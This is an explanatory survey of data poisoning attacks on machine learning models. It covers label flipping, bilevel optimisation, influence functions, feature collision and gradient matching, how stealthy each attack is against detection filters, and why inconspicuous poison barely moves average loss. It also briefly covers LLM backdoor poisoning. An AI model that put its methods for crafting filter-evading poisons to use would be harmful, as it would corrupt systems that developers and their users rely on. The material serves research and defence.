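# The trade-off between stealth and damage in data poisoning attacks

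## What do stealth and damage mean in a poisoning attack?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model has faults its developer did not intend. Most developers get some of their data from the public web, users or contractors, and an attacker can insert poisoned examples through any of these sources. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail around 2016 to try to corrupt its spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. NIST also notes that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world, and that the documented cases affected systems that kept training on new data from users.

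A poisoner usually wants the poison to have an effect and to go unnoticed. Whether these goals conflict depends a good deal on what counts as an effect and what counts as noticing, though a long line of research treats them as conflicting.

### What the attacker controls

A model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. A loss function ℓ measures how badly the model's output fits a given example, and training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over all n examples:

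L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, such as the text of an email, and yᵢ is its label, such as "spam" or "legitimate". In practice developers often add a penalty on large parameters, as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, do, but the average is the part that poison acts on. If poisoned examples make up a share λ of the training set, the average splits in two:

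L(θ) = (1 − λ) × (average loss on clean examples) + λ × (average loss on poisoned examples)

The attacker shapes the last term by writing the poisoned examples. They cannot change the remaining clean examples, the type of model or the training algorithm, so the attack has to work through the developer's own minimisation. An attacker who tampers with the training procedure itself has much more control. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this model poisoning and distinguishes it from data poisoning.

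The share λ is the poison rate. Many papers instead report the poison ratio ε, the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) gives the conversion λ = ε/(1 + ε). Three poisons added to 100 clean examples make a ratio of 3% and a rate of 2.9%, a negligible difference. The difference becomes large at higher values, since a ratio of 100% means that half the training set is poison, and a ratio of 300% means that three quarters of it is. If the attacker alters every example, the rate is 100% and the ratio has no finite value.

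Papers make different assumptions about how much the attacker knows. Koh and colleagues let the attacker see the clean training data, the test data and the developer's training procedure, because a defence should hold even against an attacker who knows this much. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also lets the attacker see the parameter values at every step of training. Results under such assumptions describe a worst case, and a real outsider may achieve less. In *SCR* (2026), which presents a method for finding poisoned images, the defender holds the whole training set, decides how to train and has a few clean examples for reference, but does not know whether anyone has poisoned the data, how much of it is poisoned, by what method or for what purpose.

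### Three goals, with a spam filter as the example

An indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, aims to lower a model's accuracy across ordinary inputs. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues mounted one against SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Their attacker sends emails full of everyday words. The victim's system correctly labels these emails as spam, so when the filter is next retrained, it starts to treat the everyday words as signs of spam.

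The attack changes the scores of rare words most. Suppose a word occurs in 5 of 5,000 legitimate emails and in none of 5,000 spam emails. Its raw score is 0, the strongest possible sign of legitimate mail. Adding 101 attack emails that all contain the word raises its frequency in spam to about 2%, compared with 0.1% in legitimate mail, and its raw score to 0.95 out of 1. SpamBayes smooths these scores, so the actual increase is smaller. Even so, with a poison rate of 1%, an attack that drew its words from online discussion groups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages, enough to make it useless to most users.

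A targeted attack aims to change the output on a few chosen inputs. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who wants a rival's bid to go to the victim's spam folder and has no need to disturb the rest of the victim's mail. The attack emails contain words that the bid is likely to contain, such as the names of the rival's products and staff. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in each target message still changed the classification of 60% of the targets.

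A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) gives the example of a specific keyword in an email. Suppose the attacker gets some spam containing an odd word into the training set under the label "legitimate". The filter learns to associate the word with legitimate mail but otherwise sorts as before, so the attacker can then add the word to any spam to get it through. Unlike in a targeted attack, the attacker doesn't have to choose the targets before training, but must be able to place the trigger in the input later, which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) lists as a separate capability.

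### Five things called stealth

Fendley and colleagues found that researchers use "stealthiness" for different properties. Some use it to mean that poisons are hard to detect, others that the attacker needs only a small share of the data. The term has at least five meanings.

The most intuitive kind of stealth is that a poisoned example looks normal to a person. In a clean-label attack, a person would judge every label correct, but the examples themselves may still look strange. The dictionary emails that Nelson and colleagues sent carry the right label, yet anyone who opened one would find tens of thousands of unrelated words. With images, an attacker can make changes to the pixels that are too faint to see. Changes to text are harder to hide, because inserting a single "no" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

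Stealth can also mean that a poisoned example is not a statistical outlier. A sanitization filter scores every training example for suspicion and discards those above a threshold. The examples it would let through form its feasible set. One filter that Koh and colleagues studied scores each example by its distance from the average of its class, and the defender might discard the most distant 5%. An example can pass such a filter and still look abnormal to a person. For instance, a filter based on word counts ignores word order, so gibberish with unremarkable counts can pass it. Koh and colleagues accept that poisoned examples that are valid in their set-up may look odd to a human expert.

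The third meaning of stealth is that there are few poisoned examples. A spot check is less likely to find a small number, and an outsider often can't get more than that into the data. But whether the amount of poison is small depends on the unit. When 2% of messages were poisoned, the dictionary attack added more than six times as many words as all the clean mail contained, so a defender would notice it more easily by counting words than by counting messages.

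Fourth, an attack may leave clean accuracy unchanged, so that routine testing does not reveal it. Indiscriminate attacks almost by definition lack this kind of stealth, since they aim to reduce overall accuracy. NIST observes that defenders can usually detect them by monitoring standard performance metrics, though by then the developer has already paid for the training. Backdoors are much harder to detect through routine testing. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that typical evaluations can miss them because the malicious behaviour appears only under very specific conditions.

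Finally, the finished model may pass inspection by a defender, who might search for a small change to the input that forces the same output every time, or look for unusual patterns in the model's internal activations. A backdoored model can fail such a test even if its clean accuracy is perfect.

An attack can have one kind of stealth and lack another. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes an attacker who keeps the poison rate at 3% to limit detection and wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent, but who also gives the poisoned examples wrong labels, which a person reading them could notice. Authors disagree about how to classify such attacks. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies certain backdoors as "non-stealthy" because the changes to the data are conspicuous, while acknowledging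 that the models perform normally on benign inputs. Those backdoors would count as stealthy for some authors in Fendley and colleagues' review, who define stealth as unchanged clean performance.

### Measuring damage

The simplest measure of damage is the drop in accuracy on a clean test set. Lu and colleagues cite an attack on a small image network that recognises handwritten digits. At a poison ratio of 3%, the network's accuracy fell from 99.13% to 98.02%. This drop of 1.11 percentage points means the network made more than twice as many mistakes.

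Theoretical work often uses excess risk instead, which is the poisoned model's average loss on clean data minus the clean model's. Excess risk can reflect harm that does not change accuracy. For example, a spam filter might give a legitimate email a 90% probability of being legitimate before poisoning and 60% after. The filter still classifies the email correctly, so accuracy is unchanged, but the logarithmic loss on that email rises from about 0.11 to 0.51.

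Neither figure suits a targeted attack or a backdoor, so researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted or triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. An attack that blocks one chosen email out of a test set of 10,000 has a success rate of 100% but lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. A "highly effective attack" may therefore ruin a model's accuracy or barely change it, depending on the measure. Researchers commonly average the success rate over randomly selected targets, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that this average hides how much inputs differ in their vulnerability to poisoning.

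### Measuring detection

Researchers judge a filter by the share of poisoned examples it catches (the true positive rate) and the share of clean examples it wrongly removes (the false positive rate). Both rates are needed because a filter that deletes the entire dataset catches every poisoned example but also removes every clean one. A stricter threshold raises both rates. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation.

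*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) reports on attacks against a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. On one task, a detector reached an AUC of 0.864 against an aggressive version of the attack, with a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 6%. Against a stealthier version, the AUC was 0.509.

Even the better result would be less reassuring if a filter for training data had the same two rates. Among 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, it would remove 40 poisoned examples and 594 clean ones. Sixty poisoned examples would remain, and about 15 of every 16 deletions would be mistakes. Filtering can also leave the defender worse off. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), which studies models that predict a number, most defences did more damage than having no defence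 when the attack prioritised stealth.

A detection score applies only to a specific attack and a specific detector. Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each incoming email and rejects the emails that make the filter worse. In a small preliminary test, the defence caught 100% of the dictionary attack's emails and flagged no non-attack emails. It could not tell the targeted attack's emails from ordinary spam, because they make the filter misclassify a future message that the defender does not yet have.

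### The claimed trade-off

In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) describe a continuum from poisons that have little effect and are hard to detect to poisons that have a large effect and are easy to detect. By detection they mean a search for outliers. NIST describes a similar trade-off between success and detectability for backdoors, whose poisons are easier to clean out when the attacker controls more of the data. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that adding more poison makes an attack harder to undo but easier to detect.

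The general claim is that poisons which pass for ordinary data tend to do little harm to a model's overall accuracy, and that poisons which do great harm tend to differ from ordinary data, in kind or in number, enough for a filter or a person to spot them.

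## How do the main kinds of attack differ in damage and visibility?

Most of the attacks that support this claim date from before 2021 and belong to one of four families. An attacker can flip labels, optimise new examples to do as much harm as possible, use influence functions to make faint changes to training images, or craft correctly labelled images that make the model misclassify one chosen input. Many of the older experiments used simple models and small datasets, some with only 100 training examples, so they are better evidence of how the attacks differ than of how they would affect a large system today.

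### Label flipping

A label-flipping attacker changes the labels of some training examples and leaves the inputs alone. For example, an attacker could poison a spam filter by reporting legitimate emails as spam. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that such poisons contain no strange artefacts that might alert the victim. It also describes 2011 work by Biggio and colleagues, who flipped labels both at random and by design and found that well-chosen flips did harm even when the victim used a robust training method.

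Randomly flipping a few labels does little damage. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) added ten randomly mislabelled digits to 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits. The error rate of a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted pixel values, rose from 2% to 2.1%.

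Choosing which labels to flip makes the attack much stronger, but the best choice is very hard to find. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to pick 20 examples out of 100, and the attacker would have to retrain the model for each one to measure the harm. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) uses a greedy shortcut. The attacker flips one label, retrains the model, records its loss on a separate set of examples and restores the label. After trying every example, the attacker keeps the most harmful flip and repeats the search on the remaining labels. Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples takes 1,810 training runs, which is feasible for a small linear classifier but not for a large network.

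The attacker in this experiment knew the training data and the learning algorithm. Flipping 20% of the labels raised the classifier's average error to 2.8 times its value without the attack on a breast cancer dataset, 4.5 times on spam and 6 times on telling the digit 1 from the digit 7.

These poisons can be detected because their labels disagree with those of similar examples. Flipping a label harms a linear classifier most when the example lies far from the boundary with the other class, where nearly all its neighbours carry the original label. Paudice and colleagues propose a defence that finds the k nearest neighbours of each training example and, if a large enough share of them have the same label, gives the example that label. With 20% of labels flipped, this defence brought the error back to about its level without poisoning on the cancer and spam data, and close to that level on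 the digits.

The defence can introduce errors where two classes overlap, because an example with a correct label may have neighbours from the other class. It slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack. The defender also needed 100 trusted examples to choose k, as many as were in the training set.

### Gradient-optimised poisons

An attacker who can choose inputs as well as labels has many more options. The attacker's problem is then to find a set of poisons P that solves

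maximise L_val(θ\*), where θ\* minimises the training loss on the clean data plus P

Here L_val is the model's average loss on clean examples that the attacker has set aside. This is bilevel optimisation, in which the attacker's maximisation contains the victim's minimisation, because every change to a poison changes the model the victim trains.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) solves an approximate version of the problem for support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary between two classes with the widest possible margin. The attacker copies an example from one class and gives it the other class's label, then uses a formula to predict how the trained boundary would shift if the copy moved slightly in any direction. The attacker moves the copy a small step in the direction that raises L_val fastest, updates the model, and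 repeats until L_val stops rising.

In example runs on pairs of MNIST digits, adding one such poison to 100 training images raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started from a random label flip, and optimising the poison raised the error significantly above what the flip alone had caused. Results varied a good deal between runs, which Biggio and colleagues attribute partly to the small datasets.

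The optimisation tends to push poisons away from the clean data. For a linear classifier, the loss can keep rising as the poison moves outward, so Biggio and colleagues had to stop the search at a fixed limit. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the poison ended up in a corner of the allowed square. The changes were visible in the digit experiments, where the lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1 gradually straightened and a 4 labelled as a 0 acquired a ring of noise.

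The original method is too slow for neural networks because it has to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. For a network with 450,000 parameters, that matrix would have about 200 billion entries. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided the inversion by running a limited number of training steps, then tracing them backwards to calculate how each poisoned example affected the result. At a poison rate of 15%, their attack raised the error of two linear spam classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to as much as 25%. When a logistic regression was trained to classify all ten MNIST digits, a poison rate of just under 6% almost doubled its error.

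*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an ordinary outlier filter would catch such poisons. The defender starts with a small set of trusted examples from each class. One version of the filter measures the distance from a new example to the nearest of 20 trusted examples with the same label, and discards the new example if that distance exceeds a threshold set to keep 99% of trusted examples.

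When the task was to tell the digit 1 from 7, the bilevel attack at a poison ratio of 20% (a rate of 16.7%) raised the average error from 3.7% to 39.1%, with wide variation between runs. The filter removed most of this harm, but the error was still 7%, nearly twice the clean figure.

The same experiments included label flipping, which makes them unusually useful. Both attacks aimed to lower accuracy in general, and both faced the same filter on the same data:

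| Spam classifier, 20% poison | Error without filter | Error with filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 11.2% | 11.3% |
| Bilevel poisons | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Random label flips | 18.0% | 14.9% |

Without the filter, the bilevel poisons did more damage than the random flips. With it, they added only about 0.4 percentage points to the original error, while the random flips added 3.7. Paudice and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between an attack's effectiveness and its detectability. They attribute the result to distance, because a randomly flipped example tends to lie closer to genuine examples of its new class than an optimised poison does.

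This result is compatible with the success of relabelling by neighbours, because the two defences make different comparisons. The outlier filter compares an example with trusted examples that share its label, and many spam and legitimate emails are similar enough for a flipped email to pass. The relabelling defence compares an email's label with the labels around it, so it can catch a flip even if the email is not an outlier. The flips also differed, since the greedy attack used the most harmful ones and those in the table were random. When Paudice and colleagues flipped the examples that would have the largest errors under their new labels, the outlier filter worked well on the digits but had limited success on spam.

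Bilevel poisons can look normal. Muñoz-González and colleagues also attacked a convolutional neural network, a type of network designed for images, by adding ten poisons to 1,000 training digits. The poisons had wrong labels but were visually indistinguishable from the original images, and they raised the error only slightly, not significantly. Under the same conditions, ten poisons optimised against a logistic regression were visibly altered and raised its error from 2% to 4.3%. The less visible poisons therefore did less damage, though this was one small experiment at a poison rate of about 1%.

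### Small, influence-guided changes to images

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) extends the idea to small changes in the example itself. It uses this to calculate how to change each pixel of a training image so that the model is more likely to get a chosen test image wrong.

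The victim's model sorted photographs of dogs and fish. It used a large network that other researchers had already trained, and the victim retrained only the last layer, on 1,800 images. The attacker estimated how changing each pixel of one training image would affect the model, nudged every pixel in the harmful direction, retrained the last layer, and repeated this up to 100 times. The changes had to stay small enough to disappear when the image was rounded to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. A person could not see such changes, but saving the image in an ordinary format would erase them, so an attacker would have to deliver it at higher precision.

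The model originally classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang attacked each of the 591 separately, with these results:

| Training images changed | Poison rate | Chosen predictions flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.06% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.56% | all but one |

The poisoned images were much easier to distinguish by their features, the numbers that the network's last hidden layer computes from an image and that determine its final classification. The attack moved an image by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about 100% when measured in features. Koh and Liang therefore suggest that a defender might detect the attack by examining the features, though they did not test this.

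Koh and Liang describe their attack as mathematically equivalent to the one by Biggio and colleagues, who had to alter their digits visibly. The models and goals of the two experiments probably explain much of the difference in visibility. A support vector machine that works directly on pixels can respond only weakly to a faint change, whereas a deep network can turn the same change into a large shift in features. Koh and Liang also needed to flip only one prediction at a time, while Biggio and colleagues wanted to raise the error on a whole test set.

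An experiment with 30 test photographs of the same dog falls somewhere in between. Koh and Liang flipped the model's predictions on 16 of them by imperceptibly changing one training image. That image contained both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training image. The test photographs varied in pose and background, but because they all showed one dog, we can't tell from the result how much the same change could have raised the error on dogs in general.

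Defenders can use influence functions too. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails and simulated a person checking the labels one by one. The simulated checker repaired the dataset faster by starting with the emails that most influenced the model than by starting with those that had the highest loss or checking in random order.

### Clean-label poisons

The images that Koh and Liang altered kept their correct labels, so theirs was already a clean-label attack. Later researchers designed attacks specifically for a victim who checks every label. In the first of these methods, feature collision, the attacker wants to have a target image t misclassified and starts from a base image b of another class. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, look for the poison x that minimises

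‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) stands for the network's features for x. The left-hand term is small when the poison has nearly the same features as the target. The right-hand term is small when it has nearly the same pixels as the base image, and the weight β sets how much that matters. If t is a fish and b is a dog, the resulting image looks like a dog to a person, who labels it "dog", but it has the features of one particular fish. To fit the label, training has to move the boundary so that the poison falls on the dog side, and the fish tends to end up there as well.

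Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on the same task as Koh and Liang, sorting dogs from fish with a pretrained network. One poison among 1,801 training images made the model misclassify the target in all 1,099 attempts. The model's accuracy on other images fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by 0.4 at worst. They note that the perfect success rate depended on the last layer having more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images, which let it fit every label, including the poison's.

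The attack becomes much harder when the victim retrains the whole network. A single poison then failed, because training changed the early layers so that they no longer represented the poison and the target similarly. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues made about 50 poisons from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at up to 30% opacity. These poisons made up 0.1% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. About 60% of attacks succeeded when the target was a bird and the base images were dogs. The blended copy was hard to notice in these images but more apparent when the attacker hid an aeroplane in pictures of frogs.

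Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, took a different approach that works when the victim trains a network from scratch. Training moves the parameters step by step, and the gradient of the loss determines the direction of each step. An attacker could easily control the outcome by adding the target image itself to the training set with the wrong label, since its gradient would then pull the model towards the error. A person checking the labels would notice, however. In gradient matching, the attacker instead finds faint changes to correctly labelled images whose combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. The attacker minimises

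1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ ‖g_poison‖)

where g_target is the gradient for the target with the wrong label and g_poison is the sum of the poisons' gradients. The expression is 0 when the two point in exactly the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The closer the match, the more the victim's ordinary training also teaches the model to misclassify the target.

Earlier work had already poisoned networks trained from scratch. *MetaPoison* (2020) used an approximate form of bilevel optimisation, which Geiping and colleagues calculate takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data. Gradient matching needs one pretrained network and about as much computation as one pass. This made it practical on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, where changing 0.1% of the images by less than 8 brightness levels out of 255 was enough to make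 a network misclassify a chosen target.

A more recent comparison puts these methods side by side. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, attacked CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, a rate of 1%, and ran 20 trials at each of three limits on how far a pixel could change. They included bullseye polytope, a refinement of feature collision that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space. The last column gives the average number of poisons that one defence, Deep k-NN, found:

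| Attack | Largest pixel change (of 255) | Attack success rate | Poisons found, of 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 8 | 15% | 34 |
| Feature collision | 22 | 35% | 115 |
| Bullseye polytope | 8 | 100% | 65 |
| Bullseye polytope | 22 | 95% | 219 |
| Gradient matching | 8 | 75% | 19 |
| Gradient matching | 22 | 100% | 56 |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 95% in every case. However, the attacks were tested on different kinds of victim. For feature collision and bullseye polytope, the victim adapted a pretrained network that the attacker knew, while for gradient matching the victim trained from scratch.

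Deep k-NN checks each image against its neighbours by comparing features instead of raw inputs. It discards an image if its label is not the most common one among the k images with the most similar features. This can expose a clean-label poison because the attack relies on a mismatch between label and features. For example, a poisoned image of a dog may look correctly labelled to a person, but if it has the features of a fish, most of its neighbours will probably be labelled "fish".

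The success of this kind of filtering varies widely. In *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), which introduced the Deep k-NN filter, the filter caught 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and removed only 0.6% of the clean images. A filter based on distance from the class centre caught about half of the poisons. In tests in *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), both kinds of filter could stop the attack completely, but Deep k-NN had to discard 26 images to do so and the distance filter 50. However, Han and colleagues found that Deep k-NN caught on average 7% to 23% of feature-collision poisons and 4% to 11% of gradient-matching poisons.

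Part of the explanation may be that many of the feature-collision poisons in the 2026 tests never reached the target's neighbourhood, which would make them harder to find and less effective. Their low success rate of 15% to 35% is consistent with this. The 2019 tests also computed features with a network trained only on clean data. Gradient matching, by contrast, succeeds without making any single poison resemble the target, so comparing poisons with their neighbours reveals less.

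Deep k-NN seemed to stop most gradient-matching attacks even though it missed most of the poisons. At the smallest pixel limit, the attack success rate fell from 75% to 10%, but clean accuracy also fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Deleting about 200 of 50,000 images would not normally lower accuracy by five percentage points, so some other difference in training probably contributed to both changes.

People do little better than the filter. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected samples from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisons that had altered inputs and correct labels. But when given two confirmed poisons and 20 confirmed clean images for comparison, Han and colleagues' own method found at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every CIFAR-10 test of these three attacks, and discarded no more than 2% of the training set.

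### Goal and stealth change together

Across the four families, the poisons that look most ordinary also reduce overall accuracy the least, but the attackers' goals differ too. Most label-flipping and bilevel attacks were meant to raise the general error rate, while Koh and Liang, Shafahi and colleagues, and Geiping and colleagues mostly wanted to change one prediction. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) notes that targeted clean-label attacks aim at specific examples rather than overall accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues did not attempt widespread damage, so the 0.2-point drop they measured is weak evidence that inconspicuous poisons cannot cause it.

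A method's name is also not enough to determine what damage an attack does or how visible it is. *MetaPoison* uses bilevel optimisation to make clean-label poisons for single targets. Muñoz-González and colleagues used one bilevel algorithm both to raise the error on all digits and to have 8s misread as 3s. The second attack increased the error on 8s from about 20% to 50% at a poison rate of just under 4%. The label "influence-based" is also ambiguous. Koh and Liang used influence functions to flip single predictions with invisible changes, but Koh, Steinhardt and Liang later designed several indiscriminate attacks to defeat sanitization, and one of them is also an influence attack.

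A fair test would keep the attacker's goal fixed and vary how conspicuous the poisons are. The comparison of label flips with bilevel poisons by Paudice and colleagues comes close. It supports the trade-off, but only for linear classifiers and a few simple filters. The attack on a convolutional network by Muñoz-González and colleagues was also indiscriminate, but it used only ten poisons, which is too few to rule out a stronger attack.

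Beyond these cases, we have to infer the pattern from separate experiments that used different models, datasets and defences. Han and colleagues come closest to a common protocol, but they test only clean-label attacks with chosen targets or triggers. Zhao and colleagues, whose survey covers all these families in deep learning, call for standardised benchmarks. The figures below therefore show what researchers have achieved with each family, but do not compare the families on equal terms.

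| Family | Usual goal | Typical poison rate | Reported damage | Telltale sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label flipping | Lower accuracy in general | Up to 20% | Error 2.8 to 6 times as high with chosen flips; much less with a few random ones | Label disagrees with those of similar examples |
| Gradient-optimised (bilevel) | Lower accuracy in general | 1% to 17% | Error up from 3.7% to 39.1% at the highest rate | Far from clean examples with the same label; often visibly altered |
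| Influence-guided image changes | Flip one prediction | 0.06% to 0.6% | 57% of targets flipped with one image, nearly all with ten | Invisible in pixels, but a large shift in features |
| Feature collision | Flip one prediction | 0.06% to 1% | 15% to 100% of targets flipped, depending on how the victim trains | Features resemble those of another class |
| Gradient matching | Flip one prediction | 0.1% to 1% | 75% to 100% of targets flipped at a 1% rate | Weak: comparison with neighbours found 4% to 11% of poisons |

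## Why does an inconspicuous poison barely change overall accuracy?

The clean-label attacks flipped chosen predictions but hardly changed accuracy on other inputs. They weren't designed to lower accuracy, but there is also a mathematical reason for the difference. A small amount of poison changes the trained parameters slightly. Training has already minimized the average loss on clean data, so a slight change in the parameters barely affects it. The loss on a single input is usually not at its minimum, so the same change affects it much more.

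### How far poison moves the parameters

The combined loss from earlier is (1 − λ)L₀(θ) + λL_P(θ), where L₀(θ) is the average loss on the clean examples and L_P(θ) is the average loss on the poisoned examples. Let θ₀ be the parameters that minimise L₀.

The gradient of a loss, written ∇, lists its slopes, one for each parameter. At a minimum all the slopes are zero, so the gradient of L₀ is zero at θ₀. The gradient of the combined loss at that point is λg, where

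g = ∇L_P(θ₀) − ∇L₀(θ₀)

is the difference between the average poison gradient and the average clean gradient. Unless g happens to be zero, training moves the parameters away from θ₀ until the combined slopes are zero again.

How far they move depends on the curvature of the clean loss. This is a matrix H of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slopes change as the parameters move. A small move Δ changes the gradient by about HΔ. For the new gradient to be zero, HΔ has to cancel λg, so

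Δ ≈ −λH⁻¹g

With a single parameter, multiplying by H⁻¹ means dividing by the curvature. The same poison moves the parameter much further if the loss forms a nearly flat valley than if it forms a steep-sided one, where a small move is enough to cancel the poison's gradient.

The influence function is the same formula for one example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* shows that giving an example z a little extra weight w moves the parameters by about −wH⁻¹∇ℓ(θ₀; z). Adding one example to n others corresponds to w = 1/n. If the attacker alters an existing example instead, the new version's gradient minus the old version's takes the place of ∇ℓ. To first order, the effects of several poisons add up, so only their average gradient appears in g.

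Koh and Liang checked the estimate on a logistic regression trained to classify all ten MNIST digits. They took a misclassified test image and found the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on it. They removed each image in turn and retrained the model. The actual changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones.

### Why the average loss hardly responds

To find the excess risk, expand the clean loss around θ₀:

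L₀(θ₀ + Δ) − L₀(θ₀) ≈ ∇L₀(θ₀)ᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

The first term on the right is zero because θ₀ is a minimum. Substituting Δ into the other term gives

excess risk ≈ ½λ² gᵀH⁻¹g

For a single input t, the first-order term usually doesn't vanish:

change in loss on t ≈ −λ ∇ℓ(θ₀; t)ᵀH⁻¹g

The change on a chosen input is proportional to the poison rate λ, while the excess risk is proportional to λ². At a poison rate of 1%, λ² is only 0.0001. Halving the poison rate halves the effect on that input but cuts the excess risk to a quarter.

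The two results are compatible because the clean gradients average to zero at θ₀ even though the individual gradients are not zero. When the parameters move, the loss rises on some inputs and falls on others, and to first order these changes cancel. An attacker who cares about one input can pick poisons that raise its loss, and the improvements on other inputs don't hinder the attack.

### A worked example

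Suppose the model has one parameter θ, its estimate of the mean of some numbers, and the loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)². If the clean numbers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best estimate is θ = 0, where the average clean loss is 0.5 and its curvature is 1.

An attacker supplies 1% of the data, all at the value 2. This moves the estimated mean from 0 to 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The average clean loss rises by ½ × 0.02² = 0.0002, which is 0.04% of its original 0.5. At a chosen point, −3, the loss rises from 4.5 to ½ × 3.02² = 4.5602. This increase of about 0.06 is roughly 300 times the average increase.

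For a second point, at +3, the loss falls by 0.0598 because the estimate has moved towards it. This nearly cancels the first point's rise of 0.0602, so the average change over the two points is (0.0602 − 0.0598)/2 = 0.0002, the same as the change in the average loss.

Poisons further from the clean data do more harm at the same poison rate:

| Value of the poisons | Shift in the estimate | Rise in average loss | Rise in loss at −3 |
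| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.305 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Poisons at 100 double the average loss, but any outlier filter would find them if the clean numbers follow a normal distribution, because practically no clean numbers lie 100 standard deviations from the mean. About 4.6% lie at least two standard deviations away, so a filter that discarded everything as extreme as the poisons at 2 would discard those clean examples too. The attacker would have to supply half the data to double the average loss with poisons at 2.

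In this example the size of a poison's gradient is its distance from the mean, so a filter that limits distance also limits damage. In other models, a poison that looks ordinary to a person can still have a large gradient. In logistic regression, the size of an example's gradient is the size of its input multiplied by one minus the probability the model gives to the example's label. Suppose the model is 99% sure that an email is legitimate. With the correct label, the multiplier is 0.01. If the attacker flips the label, it becomes 0.99, so the gradient is 99 times as large even though the text of the email is the same. In a deep network, as the photographs of dogs and fish showed, a change too faint to see can alter the features enough to flip a prediction.

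### The same law in linear regression

Research on synthetic training data has independently arrived at the quadratic law. It involves no attacker and examines the effect of drawing a share p of the training data from a flawed model instead of the real world.

*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) considers real data that follow one linear rule and synthetic data that follow another, with weights that differ by δ. If a fixed fraction p of the data is synthetic, the excess risk approaches about p²‖δ‖² as the dataset grows, where the squared length is weighted by how much each input varies. When both kinds of data have similar inputs, the best fit to the mixture lies a fraction p of the way from the real rule to the synthetic one, and the excess risk grows with the square of that distance. By this formula, a dataset that is 10% synthetic does 1%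 as much damage as one that is entirely synthetic.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) derives a matching term for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The extra test error is again proportional to p² when data are plentiful relative to the number of parameters.

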